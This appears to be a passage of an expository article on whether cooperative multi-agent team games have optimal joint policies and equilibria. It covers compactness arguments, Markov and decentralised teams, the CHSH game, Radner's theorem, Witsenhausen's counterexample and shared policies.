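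The largest number in the reward table gives the maximum in this case. Compactness becomes useful when a designer restricts the policies. Suppose each agent in the 10/7/0 game must play every action with probability at least 0.05, so that it keeps exploring. (Leonardos and colleagues impose a floor of this kind to keep the agents' estimates from sampled play reliable.) Then p and q lie in the closed range from 0.05 to 0.95, and J has a maximum of about 9.04 at p = q = 0.95. If the rule requires only a positive probability for each action, the range is no longer closed, and J can get arbitrarily close to 10 without reaching it.

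In a Markov team game, a stationary policy has one list of probabilities for each state, so the stationary joint policies again form a product of simplices. Continuity takes more work, because J now adds up infinitely many rewards. Fix a joint policy. Let r be the vector of average immediate rewards, one for each state, and let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Both are polynomials in the policy probabilities. The vector V of values from each starting state satisfies

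V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because each row of P adds up to 1, so multiplying a vector by γP shrinks its largest entry by at least the factor γ. No vector except zero can therefore equal γP times itself. Each entry of the inverse is a ratio of polynomials whose denominator is never zero, so V is continuous. J is a weighted average of V over the starting states, and it is continuous as well.

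The repeated 10/7/0 game with the jamming machine shows what this looks like. Let m = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q be the probability of a mismatch, which jams the machine for one step. With γ = 0.9 and the machine running at the start, the formula gives

J(p, q) = [10pq + 7(1 − p)(1 − q)] / [0.1 × (1 + 0.9m)]

Two agents who always play A earn 100, and two who choose their actions by tossing fair coins earn about 29.3. The denominator stays between 0.1 and 0.19, so J is continuous.

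Leonardos and colleagues prove more than continuity for Markov potential games, which include team games. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the slope of J changes by at most 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ times the change in the joint policy, where A is the largest number of actions any agent has. This guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. With two agents and two actions each, the factor is 7,200 for γ = 0.9 and about 7.9 million for γ = 0.99.

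### Policies with memory

Agents may also base their choices on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy lists action probabilities for every possible finite history. There are infinitely many histories, so "closed and bounded" no longer implies compact. The proof therefore uses the product topology, in which a sequence of policies converges if the action probabilities converge for each history separately.

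Under this definition the policies with memory form a compact set. With finitely many states and actions, we can number the finite histories h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Any sequence of joint policies has a subsequence whose probabilities converge at h₁, which has a further subsequence that also converges at h₂, and so on. Taking the first policy of the first subsequence, the second policy of the second and so on gives a diagonal sequence that converges at every history.

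J is continuous because discounting makes the distant future negligible. The rewards of the first T steps depend on finitely many histories, and their expected discounted sum is a polynomial in the action probabilities at those histories. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the rewards from step T onwards contribute at most γᵀM/(1 − γ) in absolute value, whatever the agents do. For M = 10, γ = 0.9 and T = 100, this bound is less than 0.003. Two joint policies that nearly agree on all short histories therefore have nearly equal values, and the extreme value theorem applies.

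The same two steps show that a best joint policy exists even if each agent sees and remembers only part of what happens. Each agent's policy then has a list of probabilities for each of its own possible records.

### The team as a single decision-maker

A Markov team game is equivalent to a Markov decision process in which a single controller sees the state and chooses every agent's action, as Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024) point out in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*. With finitely many states and actions, a best joint policy therefore exists by the standard theory of Markov decision processes.

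1. Let V*(s) be the highest value the controller can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)], where the sum runs over next states s′.
2. Start from any guess for V* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution.
3. In each state, choose a joint action a*(s) that achieves the maximum. One exists because there are finitely many.
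4. A controller who always plays a*(s) earns V*(s) from every state s. No other way of controlling the team earns more, even with memory or random signals.
5. Split a*(s) into its parts and let agent i play aᵢ*(s) in state s. All agents see the state, so together they play a*(s) without a controller.

In the game with the jamming machine, a first guess of 0 for the running state's value leads to guesses of 10, 19, 27.1 and so on. These approach 100, with errors of 90, 81 and 72.9.

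The resulting joint policy is stationary, deterministic and optimal from every state. No agent can gain by deviating from it, wherever play begins, so it is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The compactness argument alone establishes a maximum for only one distribution of starting states.

Step 5 works because the controller's best plan is deterministic, so the agents can carry it out without a shared source of randomness. They must also all follow the same plan. The two drivers in a country without traffic rules have two equally good plans, and they crash if they follow different ones.

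### Two games with no best joint policy

Suppose two agents each name a positive integer and both receive 1 − 1/(a₁ + a₂). Larger numbers always increase the reward, which approaches 1 without reaching it, so no joint policy is best. No equilibrium exists either, because each agent can gain by naming a larger number, whatever the other does. This is also true of randomised policies, since an agent can raise its average reward by adding 1 to every number it might name. The game fails the compactness condition because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

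The next game has compact action sets but a discontinuous reward. Agents 1 and 2 set sliders a₁ and a₂ anywhere from 0 to 1. Both receive a₁ × a₂ if both sliders are below 1, and nothing if either is at 1. With both sliders at 0.99 they receive 0.9801, and by moving the sliders closer to 1 they can bring the reward as close to 1 as they like. But the reward drops to 0 when the sliders reach 1, so there is no best joint policy.

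The slider game does have equilibria, but the average reward is 0 in all of them. Let m₂ be the average of agent 2's slider position, counting a position of exactly 1 as 0, and define m₁ the same way for agent 1. Agent 1's average reward is a₁ × m₂ if its position a₁ is below 1, and 0 if its position is 1. If m₂ is positive, agent 1 can improve on any position below 1 by moving closer to 1 without reaching it, so it has no best response. In an equilibrium m₂ must therefore be 0. By the same argument m₁ is 0, so the average reward, m₁ × m₂, is 0. Both sliders at 0 is an equilibrium, because neither agent can raise the reward alone.

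A team game with no best joint policy may have no equilibrium, or its equilibria may be as bad as the worst outcome in the game.

### What survives without an optimum

If J is bounded above, an ε-Nash equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, even if no joint policy attains the supremum J*. Some joint policy π has J(π) ≥ J* − ε. If one agent deviates from π, the new joint policy is still in Π, so its value is at most J*, which is at most J(π) + ε. No agent can gain more than ε, so π is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The argument doesn't require compactness or continuity, and it also covers groups of agents who deviate together.

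In the integer game, two agents who both name 50 receive 0.99, and neither can gain as much as 0.01 by naming a different integer. In the slider game, if both agents are at 0.99, neither can gain as much as 0.01 by moving alone. The bound on J is essential, because if the reward were a₁ + a₂, either agent could gain any amount by naming a larger integer.

Games with conflicting interests can lack approximate equilibria even when payoffs are bounded. Suppose two players each name a positive integer, and the player with the smaller number pays the other 1. Against any fixed opponent policy, a player can name a number so large that it almost always wins, so in an ε-equilibrium both players would have to win at least 1 − ε on average. Their winnings add up to zero, so this is impossible when ε is below 1.

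An exact optimum also exists if continuity is weakened to upper semicontinuity, which lets a function jump up at a limit point but not down. This is enough because step 3 of the extreme value proof only needs the value at the limit to be at least as high as the limit of the values. Suppose two workers load a lorry and receive a bonus proportional to the total weight, but nothing if the lorry breaks the weight limit. If a load of exactly 10 tonnes is legal, the bonus is upper semicontinuous and 10 tonnes is the best load. If the load must be strictly below 10 tonnes, no load is best because the workers can improve on every legal one. In control theory, where agents usually minimise a cost, the corresponding condition is that the cost is lower semicontinuous.

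### Average reward over an endless future

Some tasks have no natural discount factor, so designers maximise the long-run average reward per step instead. Continuity can then fail. Suppose a machine starts in a set-up phase with zero reward, which ends when both agents choose "switch" at the same step. The machine then runs forever, giving a reward of 1 at each step when both agents choose "hold" and 0 otherwise. The agents cannot tell which phase the machine is in and have no memory, so agent 1 chooses "switch" with a fixed probability p and agent 2 with a fixed probability q.

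If p and q are both positive, set-up eventually ends, and the long-run average is (1 − p)(1 − q). If either is 0, set-up never ends and the average is 0. With a₁ = 1 − p and a₂ = 1 − q, this is the slider game again. The agents can get close to an average of 1, but no joint policy is best, and every equilibrium has an average of 0.

With discounting, an optimum exists again, but it depends on the discount factor. It is p = q ≈ 0.185 for γ = 0.99 and p = q ≈ 0.045 for γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the optimal probabilities approach 0, where the long-run average drops sharply.

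The difficulty disappears if the agents see which phase the machine is in. They choose "switch" during set-up and "hold" afterwards, and their average is 1. In any game with finitely many states and actions whose agents all see the state, a best joint policy for the average reward exists, but the proof is different. There are finitely many deterministic stationary joint policies, and for each discount factor one of them is optimal, so at least one is optimal for an infinite sequence of discount factors approaching 1. For every stationary joint policy, (1 − γ)J approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1, so the policy that is optimal along this sequence has an average at least as high as that of any other stationary joint policy.

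When there are infinitely many states, researchers add conditions that make the effect of the starting state fade over time. Saldi and colleagues describe work by Nowak and Altman on average costs that assumes geometric ergodicity, which roughly means that this effect fades at an exponential rate. The machine with p = 0 is an extreme case in which the effect never fades, because the machine stays in set-up forever.

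### Continuous observations and actions

Prices, positions and sensor readings are continuous. If all agents see the state, the controller argument carries over to such problems under moderate conditions. Saldi and colleagues show that a stationary joint policy that is optimal from every state exists if the cost is bounded and continuous, the action sets are compact, the state space is locally compact and the transitions are weakly continuous. Weak continuity means that a small change in the state or the actions has only a small effect on the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. They also show that when the problem is approximated with finer and finer finite grids of states, the costs of the best joint policies for these approximations converge to the optimum.

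Existence is harder to prove when the agents observe different things. A policy then assigns an action to each of infinitely many observations, and a proof by compactness needs a definition of convergence for such policies. The definition must be loose enough that every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence, but strict enough that J does not suddenly drop at the limit.

An example shows how these demands conflict. Suppose both agents in the 10/7/0 game see the same random number y between 0 and 1. Under joint policy number n, both play A if the nth binary digit of y is 0, and B if it is 1. They always match, so they earn 8.5 on average for every n. As n grows, the digit switches between 0 and 1 more often as y goes from 0 to 1. In the limit, each agent's behaviour looks like a fair coin toss independent of y. This is a weak limit, in which the averages of all bounded continuous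 functions converge.

There are two ways to take the limit for the pair, and the proof fails with both. Taking the limit of the joint distribution of y and the two actions gives a single coin flip that both agents follow. It still earns 8.5, but agents who randomise independently cannot produce it, so it lies outside Π. Taking the limit of each agent's policy separately gives two independent coin flips, which belong to Π, but J falls from 8.5 to 4.25. The game still has an optimum, since both agents can ignore y and play A.

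In *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2014) take limits of joint distributions and add conditions that keep the limit inside Π. They begin with static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. The cost must be continuous and bounded, and the action sets must be compact. Given the state, the agents' observations must be independent. Their probability densities must also vary smoothly enough with the state, and so must the density of the state given each observation. A sensor that adds Gaussian noise to the state satisfies these smoothness conditions when the state is also Gaussian. The proof has the same outline as that of the extreme value theorem.

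1. Take joint policies whose costs approach the lowest possible cost. Because the action sets are compact, the distributions of state, observation and action that they produce do not drift off to infinity.
2. Extract a subsequence along which each agent's distribution converges. The smoothness conditions ensure that, in the limit, each agent's action still depends only on its own observation.
3. The same conditions ensure that the costs converge to the cost of the limiting joint policy, which is therefore optimal.
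4. Replace the randomised policies with deterministic ones, one agent at a time, without raising the cost.

They also give a counterexample in which one agent shares its observation with another. Each agent's distribution converges, but the joint distribution need not converge to the corresponding limit.

Saldi (2017), in *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies*, instead defines convergence separately for each agent's policy. Limits then keep the agents' randomisation independent, as with the two coins in the digit example. The difficulty is now to stop the cost from jumping up at the limit. Saldi does this by requiring each agent's observation to be a noisy signal whose distribution varies continuously with the state in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. This condition fails if the state is a number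 y that each agent sees exactly, because two different values of y produce observations with no overlap, however close they are. Saldi needs no smoothness in the reverse direction, from observation to state, and the cost only has to be lower semicontinuous. If the action sets are not compact, a further condition must stop policies from escaping to infinity, as "always name n" does in the integer game when n grows.

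When one agent's action affects what another observes, a best joint policy may not exist even if the cost is continuous and all the sets are compact. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Yüksel, 2018) shows this with a variant of a problem that Hans Witsenhausen posed in 1968. Agent 1 sees x, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and chooses a number u. Agent 2 sees u + w, where w is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, and chooses a number v. The cost is k(u − x)² + (v − u)², where k is a positive constant, so agent 1 should keep u close to x and agent 2 should guess u.

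If agent 1 chooses u = x, agent 2 sees 2, 0 or −2. Half the time it sees 0 and cannot tell whether u is 1 or −1. Its best guess is then 0, which gives a cost of 1, so the average cost is ½. If agent 1 instead moves slightly outwards, to 1 + ε or −1 − ε, agent 2 sees 2 + ε, ε, −ε or −2 − ε and can work out u exactly from any of these readings. The cost is then only kε². The agents can bring the cost as close to 0 as they like, but it can never equal 0, because that would require both u = x and a perfect guess.

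No optimal joint policy exists here because agent 1 can convey a whole bit of information through an arbitrarily small change in its action. With Gaussian noise in its reading, agent 2 would find ε and −ε harder to tell apart as ε shrank. Gupta and colleagues and Saldi both prove that an optimal joint policy exists for the Gaussian version of Witsenhausen's problem and for a similar problem in which agents relay a signal through noisy channels.

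For these dynamic teams, they use Witsenhausen's static reduction, which replaces the true distribution of each observation with a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on anyone's actions. They then multiply the cost by the ratio of the true probability density to the reference density, which leaves the average cost unchanged. The result is a static team with independent observations. The reduction is not available in the variant with w = ±1, because the possible readings depend on u and no single reference distribution gives the reading a density for every u.

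Yüksel also proves that a best joint policy exists under weaker conditions on the cost. If the observations are independent, possibly after static reduction, the cost only needs to be continuous in the actions, provided the action sets are compact or high costs keep the agents away from extreme actions. The cost may jump as the state or an observation changes, for instance when a sensor reading crosses an alarm threshold.

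### What general games need instead

Proofs that general Markov games have equilibria usually rely on fixed-point theorems, as Nash's proof for one-shot games does. Saldi and colleagues recount how A. M. Fink extended Lloyd Shapley's work on two-player games with opposed interests to general discounted games with finitely many states and actions. Fink mapped each joint policy to the agents' best responses to it, then used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some joint policy is a best response to itself.

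Besides compactness, the theorem requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Each agent's best responses must also form a convex set, and limits of best responses must be best responses to the limiting policies. Matching pennies shows why convexity matters, since it has no equilibrium if the players may not randomise. A finite team game still has one under this restriction, because any joint action with the highest reward is an equilibrium. The fixed-point proof does not show how good the equilibrium is.

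Team games and general games differ more when the state space is continuous. According to Saldi and colleagues, Yehuda Levy constructed discounted games with continuous states that have no stationary equilibrium. Saldi and colleagues prove that general games have approximate stationary equilibria if transitions satisfy setwise continuity, which applies the weak continuity condition to all bounded measurable functions, including those that jump, instead of only continuous ones. This excludes deterministic motion in which the next position is the present position plus the agents' moves, because a tiny change in a move can carry the next position across a jump. The existence result for Markov teams needs only weak continuity, so it covers such motion.

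Fixed-point proofs face another obstacle when rewards do not add up over time. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) studies games in which each agent's payoff depends on how often the agents visit each state and take each action. An agent's best responses then need not form a convex set of policies, so the usual proof does not apply. Barakat and colleagues show that the equilibria are exactly the joint policies that do not change when every agent takes a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff. That step is a continuous map, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

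If the agents share one continuous payoff and the set of joint policies is compact, a best joint policy exists by the extreme value theorem. It may have to be randomised if the payoff is not linear in each agent's probabilities. Suppose two robots each choose among three places and share a payoff that measures how evenly they divide their combined time, with its maximum at one third in each place. If each robot always makes the same choice, at least one place stays empty, but if both choose uniformly at random, they cover all three equally on average.

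## Does the argument hold when agents see different things?

The best joint policy is still an equilibrium when agents have private information, provided that "best" means best among policies in which each agent acts only on what it has seen. But this joint policy may earn much less reward than the agents could earn by pooling their observations. It is also harder to find, because the problem no longer reduces to a single controller choosing every agent's action.

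### Policies based on private observations

The standard model when agents see different things is the Dec-POMDP. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and shared reward of a Markov team game, but after each step agent i receives its own observation oᵢ instead of seeing the state. A function O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a) gives the probability of each combination of observations after joint action a leads to state s′. For example, two robots searching different floors of a building each see only their own camera image, while the state includes both floors.

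One observation may reveal little about the state, so it can help an agent to remember what it has seen and done. Agent i's policy therefore gives action probabilities for every possible history of its own observations and actions. The agents fix their policies before play begins, and J averages over everything that could happen afterward, including what each agent observes.

The proof that a best joint policy is an equilibrium still holds when agents see different things. If one agent switches to another policy based on its own record, the result is a joint policy the team could have chosen from the start, so its J cannot be higher.

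The agents also have no reason to deviate once play is under way. Suppose an agent makes a certain observation with probability 0.2, and a different action at that point would raise the team's expected reward by 5. Planning that action in advance would have raised J by 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the original policy was not a best response.

The argument that treats the team as a single decision-maker fails when agents see different things. A controller who sees every observation can choose a joint action that depends on all of them. The agents may be unable to carry out this plan separately, because agent 1's part may depend on something only agent 2 has seen. The controller's value is then only an upper limit on what the team can achieve. Saldi points out that private information also rules out standard methods for single decision-makers, such as dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards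 from its last step. According to Yüksel, these methods require each later decision-maker to know everything the earlier ones knew, which may not be true in a team.

### A game that only pooled information can win

Two agents each receive a private bit, x for agent 1 and y for agent 2. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent answers 0 or 1 without communicating. The team wins if the answers match, except when x and y are both 1, in which case the answers must differ. Both agents earn 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The game is called CHSH, after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

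If the agents could pool their bits, they would always win. Agent 1 would answer 0, and agent 2 would answer 1 only when both bits are 1. Without pooling, no joint policy wins more than three quarters of the time:

1. A deterministic policy for agent 1 consists of two answers, a₀ for x = 0 and a₁ for x = 1. Agent 2's policy consists of b₀ and b₁ in the same way.
2. To win in all four cases, the sums a₀ + b₀, a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ must be even, because the answers must match. The sum a₁ + b₁ must be odd, because the answers must differ.
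3. The four sums together would then be odd. But each answer appears in exactly two of them, so their total is 2(a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁), which is even.
4. The team therefore loses in at least one case, and each case has probability ¼.
5. Randomised policies, with or without a shared signal, average over deterministic ones, so they cannot exceed ¾ either.

Agents can get around step 5 by using quantum entanglement. If each agent holds one of two entangled particles and bases its answer on a measurement of that particle, they can win about 85% of the time, even though the particles do not let them send each other messages.

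Two agents who always answer 0 lose only when both bits are 1, so they win with the maximum probability of ¾, and their joint policy must be an equilibrium. To check this directly, suppose agent 2 always answers 0. If agent 1 sees x = 0, answering 0 always wins. If agent 1 sees x = 1, answering 0 wins when y = 0 and answering 1 wins when y = 1, so each wins half the time. Agent 1 therefore cannot gain by changing its answer to either bit, and by symmetry neither can agent 2.

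The game also has a worse equilibrium, with J = ½, in which both agents ignore their bits and toss fair coins. If one agent does this, the team wins half the time whatever the other does, so neither can raise J by changing its policy alone.

Now suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's answer before choosing its own. The team can then always win. Agent 1 answers x, which also tells agent 2 what x is, and agent 2 picks the winning answer.

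Yet both agents always answering 0 is still an equilibrium, with J = ¾. Agent 1 gains nothing by making its answer informative while agent 2 ignores it, and agent 2 gains nothing by paying attention to an answer that never varies. To start communicating, both must change their policies together.

### When person-by-person optimality is enough

Control theorists call an equilibrium of a team "person-by-person optimal", and whether a joint policy qualifies depends on who counts as a person. Witsenhausen's standard model of a team treats every action as the choice of a separate decision-maker, even if the same agent acts several times. Suppose one agent chooses A or B twice and earns 10 for two A's, 7 for two B's and 0 otherwise. Choosing B twice is person-by-person optimal if the two choices belong to separate decision-makers, but not if the agent may revise both. *Isomorphism Properties of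 Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations* (Sanjari, Basar and Yuksel, 2023) therefore distinguishes equilibria between decision-makers from equilibria between players.

Roy Radner's 1962 paper identified a class of teams in which person-by-person optimality is enough. The team must be static, so that no agent affects what another observes, and the cost that the agents share must be strictly convex and continuously differentiable in their actions. As Gupta and colleagues summarise the theorem, such a team has exactly one person-by-person optimal joint policy, and it is also team-optimal. (Radner's theorem also needs technical conditions that keep average costs finite.)

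The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that π is person-by-person optimal but another joint policy π′ has a lower average cost.

1. Let every agent move a small fraction of the way from π to π′, by choosing, for each observation, an action slightly closer to the one π′ prescribes. The team is static, so this does not change how likely any observation is.
2. For every combination of observations, the cost is convex in the actions. The average cost along the path from π to π′ is therefore convex too. It ends lower than it starts, so it must fall from the very beginning.
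3. The cost is differentiable, so its slope along the joint move is the sum of the slopes along each agent's part of the move. If the sum is negative, at least one part is negative.
4. That agent could lower the average cost by moving alone, which contradicts the assumption that π is person-by-person optimal.

Convexity rules out local minima that are worse than the global one, and differentiability rules out sharp creases, where the team could also get stuck. Suppose two agents choose numbers u₁ and u₂ to minimize the shared cost 3|u₁ − u₂| + (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)². This cost is strictly convex, and its minimum is 0, at u₁ = u₂ = 1. If both agents choose 0, the cost is 2, and if one of them then moves alone to a small positive number t, the cost rises to 2 + t + t². Because of the crease along u₁ = u₂, any move by one agent alone raises the cost, although both would gain by moving together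 toward 1.

When its conditions hold, Radner's theorem reduces a search over all possible functions to solving a few equations. Suppose agent 1 sees z₁ and chooses u₁, and agent 2 sees z₂ and chooses u₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents want u₁ + u₂ to be close to z₁ + z₂, with a penalty for effort, so they minimize the average of the loss (u₁ + u₂ − z₁ − z₂)² + u₁² + u₂². The best responses are u₁ = (z₁ − E[u₂])/2 and u₂ = (z₂ − E[u₁])/2, and the only solution to both equations is u₁ = z₁/2 and u₂ = z₂/2. By the theorem, no other pair of functions does better. The average loss is 1. If the agents pooled their observations, each would choose (z₁ + z₂)/3 and the average loss would fall to ⅔.

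The theorem does not cover finite games like CHSH. When agents maximise a reward, its convexity condition becomes concavity. Allowing randomisation makes the choices continuous, but J is then generally not concave, as in the 10/7/0 game, which has a saddle point.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

When a control problem has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a single controller who remembers everything can solve it optimally with linear rules, which multiply each observation by a constant. Radner's theorem extends this result to static teams. Gupta and colleagues credit Ho and Chu with extending it further to partially nested teams, in which an agent whose observation depends on another's action also knows what the other agent knew. Researchers had conjectured that linear rules would be optimal for decentralised teams in general, but Hans Witsenhausen disproved this in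 1968 with a two-agent, two-step problem.

A number x₀ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees x₀ exactly and adds a correction u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Agent 2 sees x₁ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and chooses u₂ to match x₁. The team pays

k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

on average, where the positive constant k sets the price of agent 1's corrections. Agent 2's choice costs nothing but relies on a noisy reading, whereas agent 1 has perfect information but pays to act. If agent 2 also saw x₀, the cost would be zero, because agent 1 would do nothing and agent 2 would choose u₂ = x₀.

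The usual benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. With linear rules, agent 1 picks a factor α and sets x₁ = αx₀. Two factors, about 0.96 and 0.04, are equally good, each giving a total cost of 0.96. With the first, agent 1 hardly changes x₀, and nearly all of the cost comes from agent 2's errors. With the second, agent 1 incurs a cost by cancelling most of x₀, which leaves agent 2 little to guess.

Both pairs of linear rules are equilibria even if the agents may use any rule, because each agent's best response to a linear rule is also linear. If agent 1's rule is linear, every variable is Gaussian, and agent 2's best estimate of x₁ is a constant multiple of its reading. If agent 2 multiplies its reading by a constant c, then for each x₀ agent 1 minimises k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (1 − c)²x₁², so it sets x₁ to a constant multiple of x₀.

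If both agents abandon their linear policies together, they can cut the cost by more than half. In Witsenhausen's policy, agent 1 moves x₀ to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. These two levels are ten noise standard deviations apart, so agent 2 can almost always tell which one agent 1 chose. Agent 1's action therefore both controls the system and sends agent 2 information. Agent 1's corrections add about 0.4042 to the cost, and agent 2's errors add about 0.00002.

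Such messages break the convexity that Radner's theorem needs. Agent 2 makes no errors if x₁ is always 0, and almost none if x₁ is 5 or −5. If x₁ is 1 or −1, noise flips the sign of agent 2's reading about 16% of the time. Agent 2's average error therefore rises and then falls as the size of x₁ grows from 0 to 5, which a convex function cannot do.

Witsenhausen's static reduction turns the problem into a static team, but it does not remove the suboptimal linear equilibria. Sanjari and colleagues prove that reductions of this kind, which do not depend on the agents' policies, preserve equilibria one for one. The static team's cost function therefore cannot meet Radner's conditions. They also show that equilibria generally do not correspond under a different reduction, in which each agent uses the others' policies to subtract the effects of their actions from its own observation.

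Later researchers improved on Witsenhausen's policy by using more levels, arranged like a staircase. Spacing the levels more closely makes agent 1's corrections smaller but increases the risk that agent 2 will mistake one level for the next. The steps in the best policies also slope slightly. If agent 2's guess stays near a level m, agent 1 minimises k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − m)², so x₁ should rise with x₀ at a rate of k²/(1 + k²), or about 0.04.

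Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning approaches to the Witsenhausen counterexample from a view of potential games*, reached a record low cost with a learning method from game theory. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, improved on it with a method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the policy. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, collected the main results and added their own, a staircase with five sloped steps on each side of zero. Their search began with highly random rules and gradually removed the randomness, which helped it avoid poor local optima. The lowest cost in the table comes from Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, whose controllers are very close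 to those Tseng and Tang found in 2017.

| Agent 1's policy (steps on each side of zero) | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One flat step (Witsenhausen) | 0.404253 |
| Two steps | 0.190 |
| Two and a half sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Three and a half sloped steps (Li and colleagues) | 0.1670790 |
| Four sloped steps (Kron and colleagues) | 0.16692462 |
| Five sloped steps (Mehmetoglu and colleagues) | 0.16692291 |
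| Numerical solver (Tseng) | 0.166897 |

Half a step means one step straddles zero. Mehmetoglu and colleagues give a loss of 0.961852 for the best linear rule, but this is slightly more than the team's loss when agent 1 does nothing, which is 25/26, or about 0.9615.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows, so corrections must be heavily penalised before messages stop being worthwhile. For σ = 5, the threshold is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's k of 0.2.

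Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, the ratio x₁/x₀ under any optimal rule for agent 1 does not approach a limit as x₀ grows. So no rule made of finitely many linear, polynomial or exponential pieces can be exactly optimal. This rules out every staircase with finitely many steps, although such a staircase may come extremely close to the lowest cost, which is still unknown.

Linear rules can be optimal even when agents have private information and can signal. Gupta and colleagues note that they are optimal in the Gaussian test channel, a related problem in which the second agent also sees only a noisy version of the first agent's action. The difference comes from the cost. According to Lu and Li, Bansal and Başar proved that linear rules are optimal for a family of such problems if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. The cost in Witsenhausen's problem includes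 (x₁ − u₂)², which contains the product x₁u₂ when expanded.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Agents with private observations often share some information, such as a public announcement or one another's past actions. The common-information approach uses this shared information to reduce the team's problem to one with a single decision-maker, a fictitious coordinator. Because the coordinator knows only this shared information, it chooses rules that turn each agent's private observations into actions, rather than choosing the actions directly.

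1. The coordinator starts with a probability distribution over the state and the agents' private information.
2. It gives each agent a rule that lists an action for every private observation the agent might have made.
3. Each agent looks up its own observation and takes the listed action.
4. When new information becomes public, the coordinator updates its distribution, taking into account the rules it has just given out, and chooses new rules.

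The coordinator uses only shared information, so each agent can work out the coordinator's choices independently. The team therefore doesn't need a real coordinator, as long as the agents agree on the same plan beforehand. Because the coordinator never forgets, dynamic programming applies again, with the probability distribution as the state and the rules as the actions.

In the version of CHSH where agent 2 sees agent 1's answer, that answer is public, so the coordinator sees it too. If the coordinator tells agent 1 always to answer 0, it learns nothing about x, and the team wins at most ¾ of the time. If it tells agent 1 to answer x, it learns x from the answer. It then tells agent 2 to answer 0 if x = 0 and the opposite of y if x = 1, and the team always wins. By comparing the two plans, the coordinator avoids the equilibrium in which agent 1's answer reveals nothing about x and agent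 2 ignores it.

The coordinator's problem is much larger. An agent with 10 possible private observations and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible rules, so with two such agents the coordinator has about 95 trillion pairs of rules to choose from at every step. It also has to plan for a continuous range of probability distributions. If private records grow longer over time, the number of rules grows too. Yüksel notes that the resulting programme may or may not be computationally tractable when the agents share only part of their information. He also constructs a dynamic programme that does not require common knowledge and applies to any team whose members act in a fixed order.

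The coordinator helps little when the agents share no information. In the original CHSH game, it has to choose one of 16 pairs of deterministic rules before the game starts, and those pairs are all the deterministic joint policies. In Witsenhausen's problem, agent 1 sees only x₀ and agent 2 sees only its noisy reading, so the coordinator would have to choose both agents' functions at the start, which is the original problem.

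## What changes when all agents must use the same policy?

Designers often give every agent in a team the same policy. Machine-learning researchers call this parameter sharing when one neural network chooses all the agents' actions and trains on their pooled experience. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) notes that pooling multiplies the data per training step by the number of matching agents, which can make training faster and more stable when the agents interact in simple ways. Agents may also share a policy because they run copies of the same software or because a firm writes one rule for every employee in a category.

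The basic proof that the best joint policy is an equilibrium fails when all agents must use the same policy. The allowed set Π then contains only joint policies of the form (σ, σ, …, σ). If one agent changes its policy alone, the new joint policy is outside Π, and being the best in Π doesn't rule out a higher reward there.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another to work. Suppose Auto has a permit only for the work district and Mobile only for the residential one, and the team earns 1 for each group that gets its ride. If Auto drives to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q, the team's expected reward is J = 1 + p − q. When the taxis share a policy, p equals q, so J is always 1. Every shared policy is therefore a best shared policy, but none is an equilibrium, because the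 team would earn more if Auto alone drove to work more often or Mobile alone drove home more often.

### Symmetric games

The conclusion changes if both taxis have both permits. The team now earns 2 if they drive to different places and 1 if they drive to the same place:

| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

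If each taxi independently drives to work with probability p, the expected reward is J = 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The taxis then earn 1.5 on average, while either plan that sends them to different places earns 2. Yet neither taxi can improve on 1.5 by changing its policy alone. If Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto earns 1.5 on average whether it drives home, drives to work or mixes the two.

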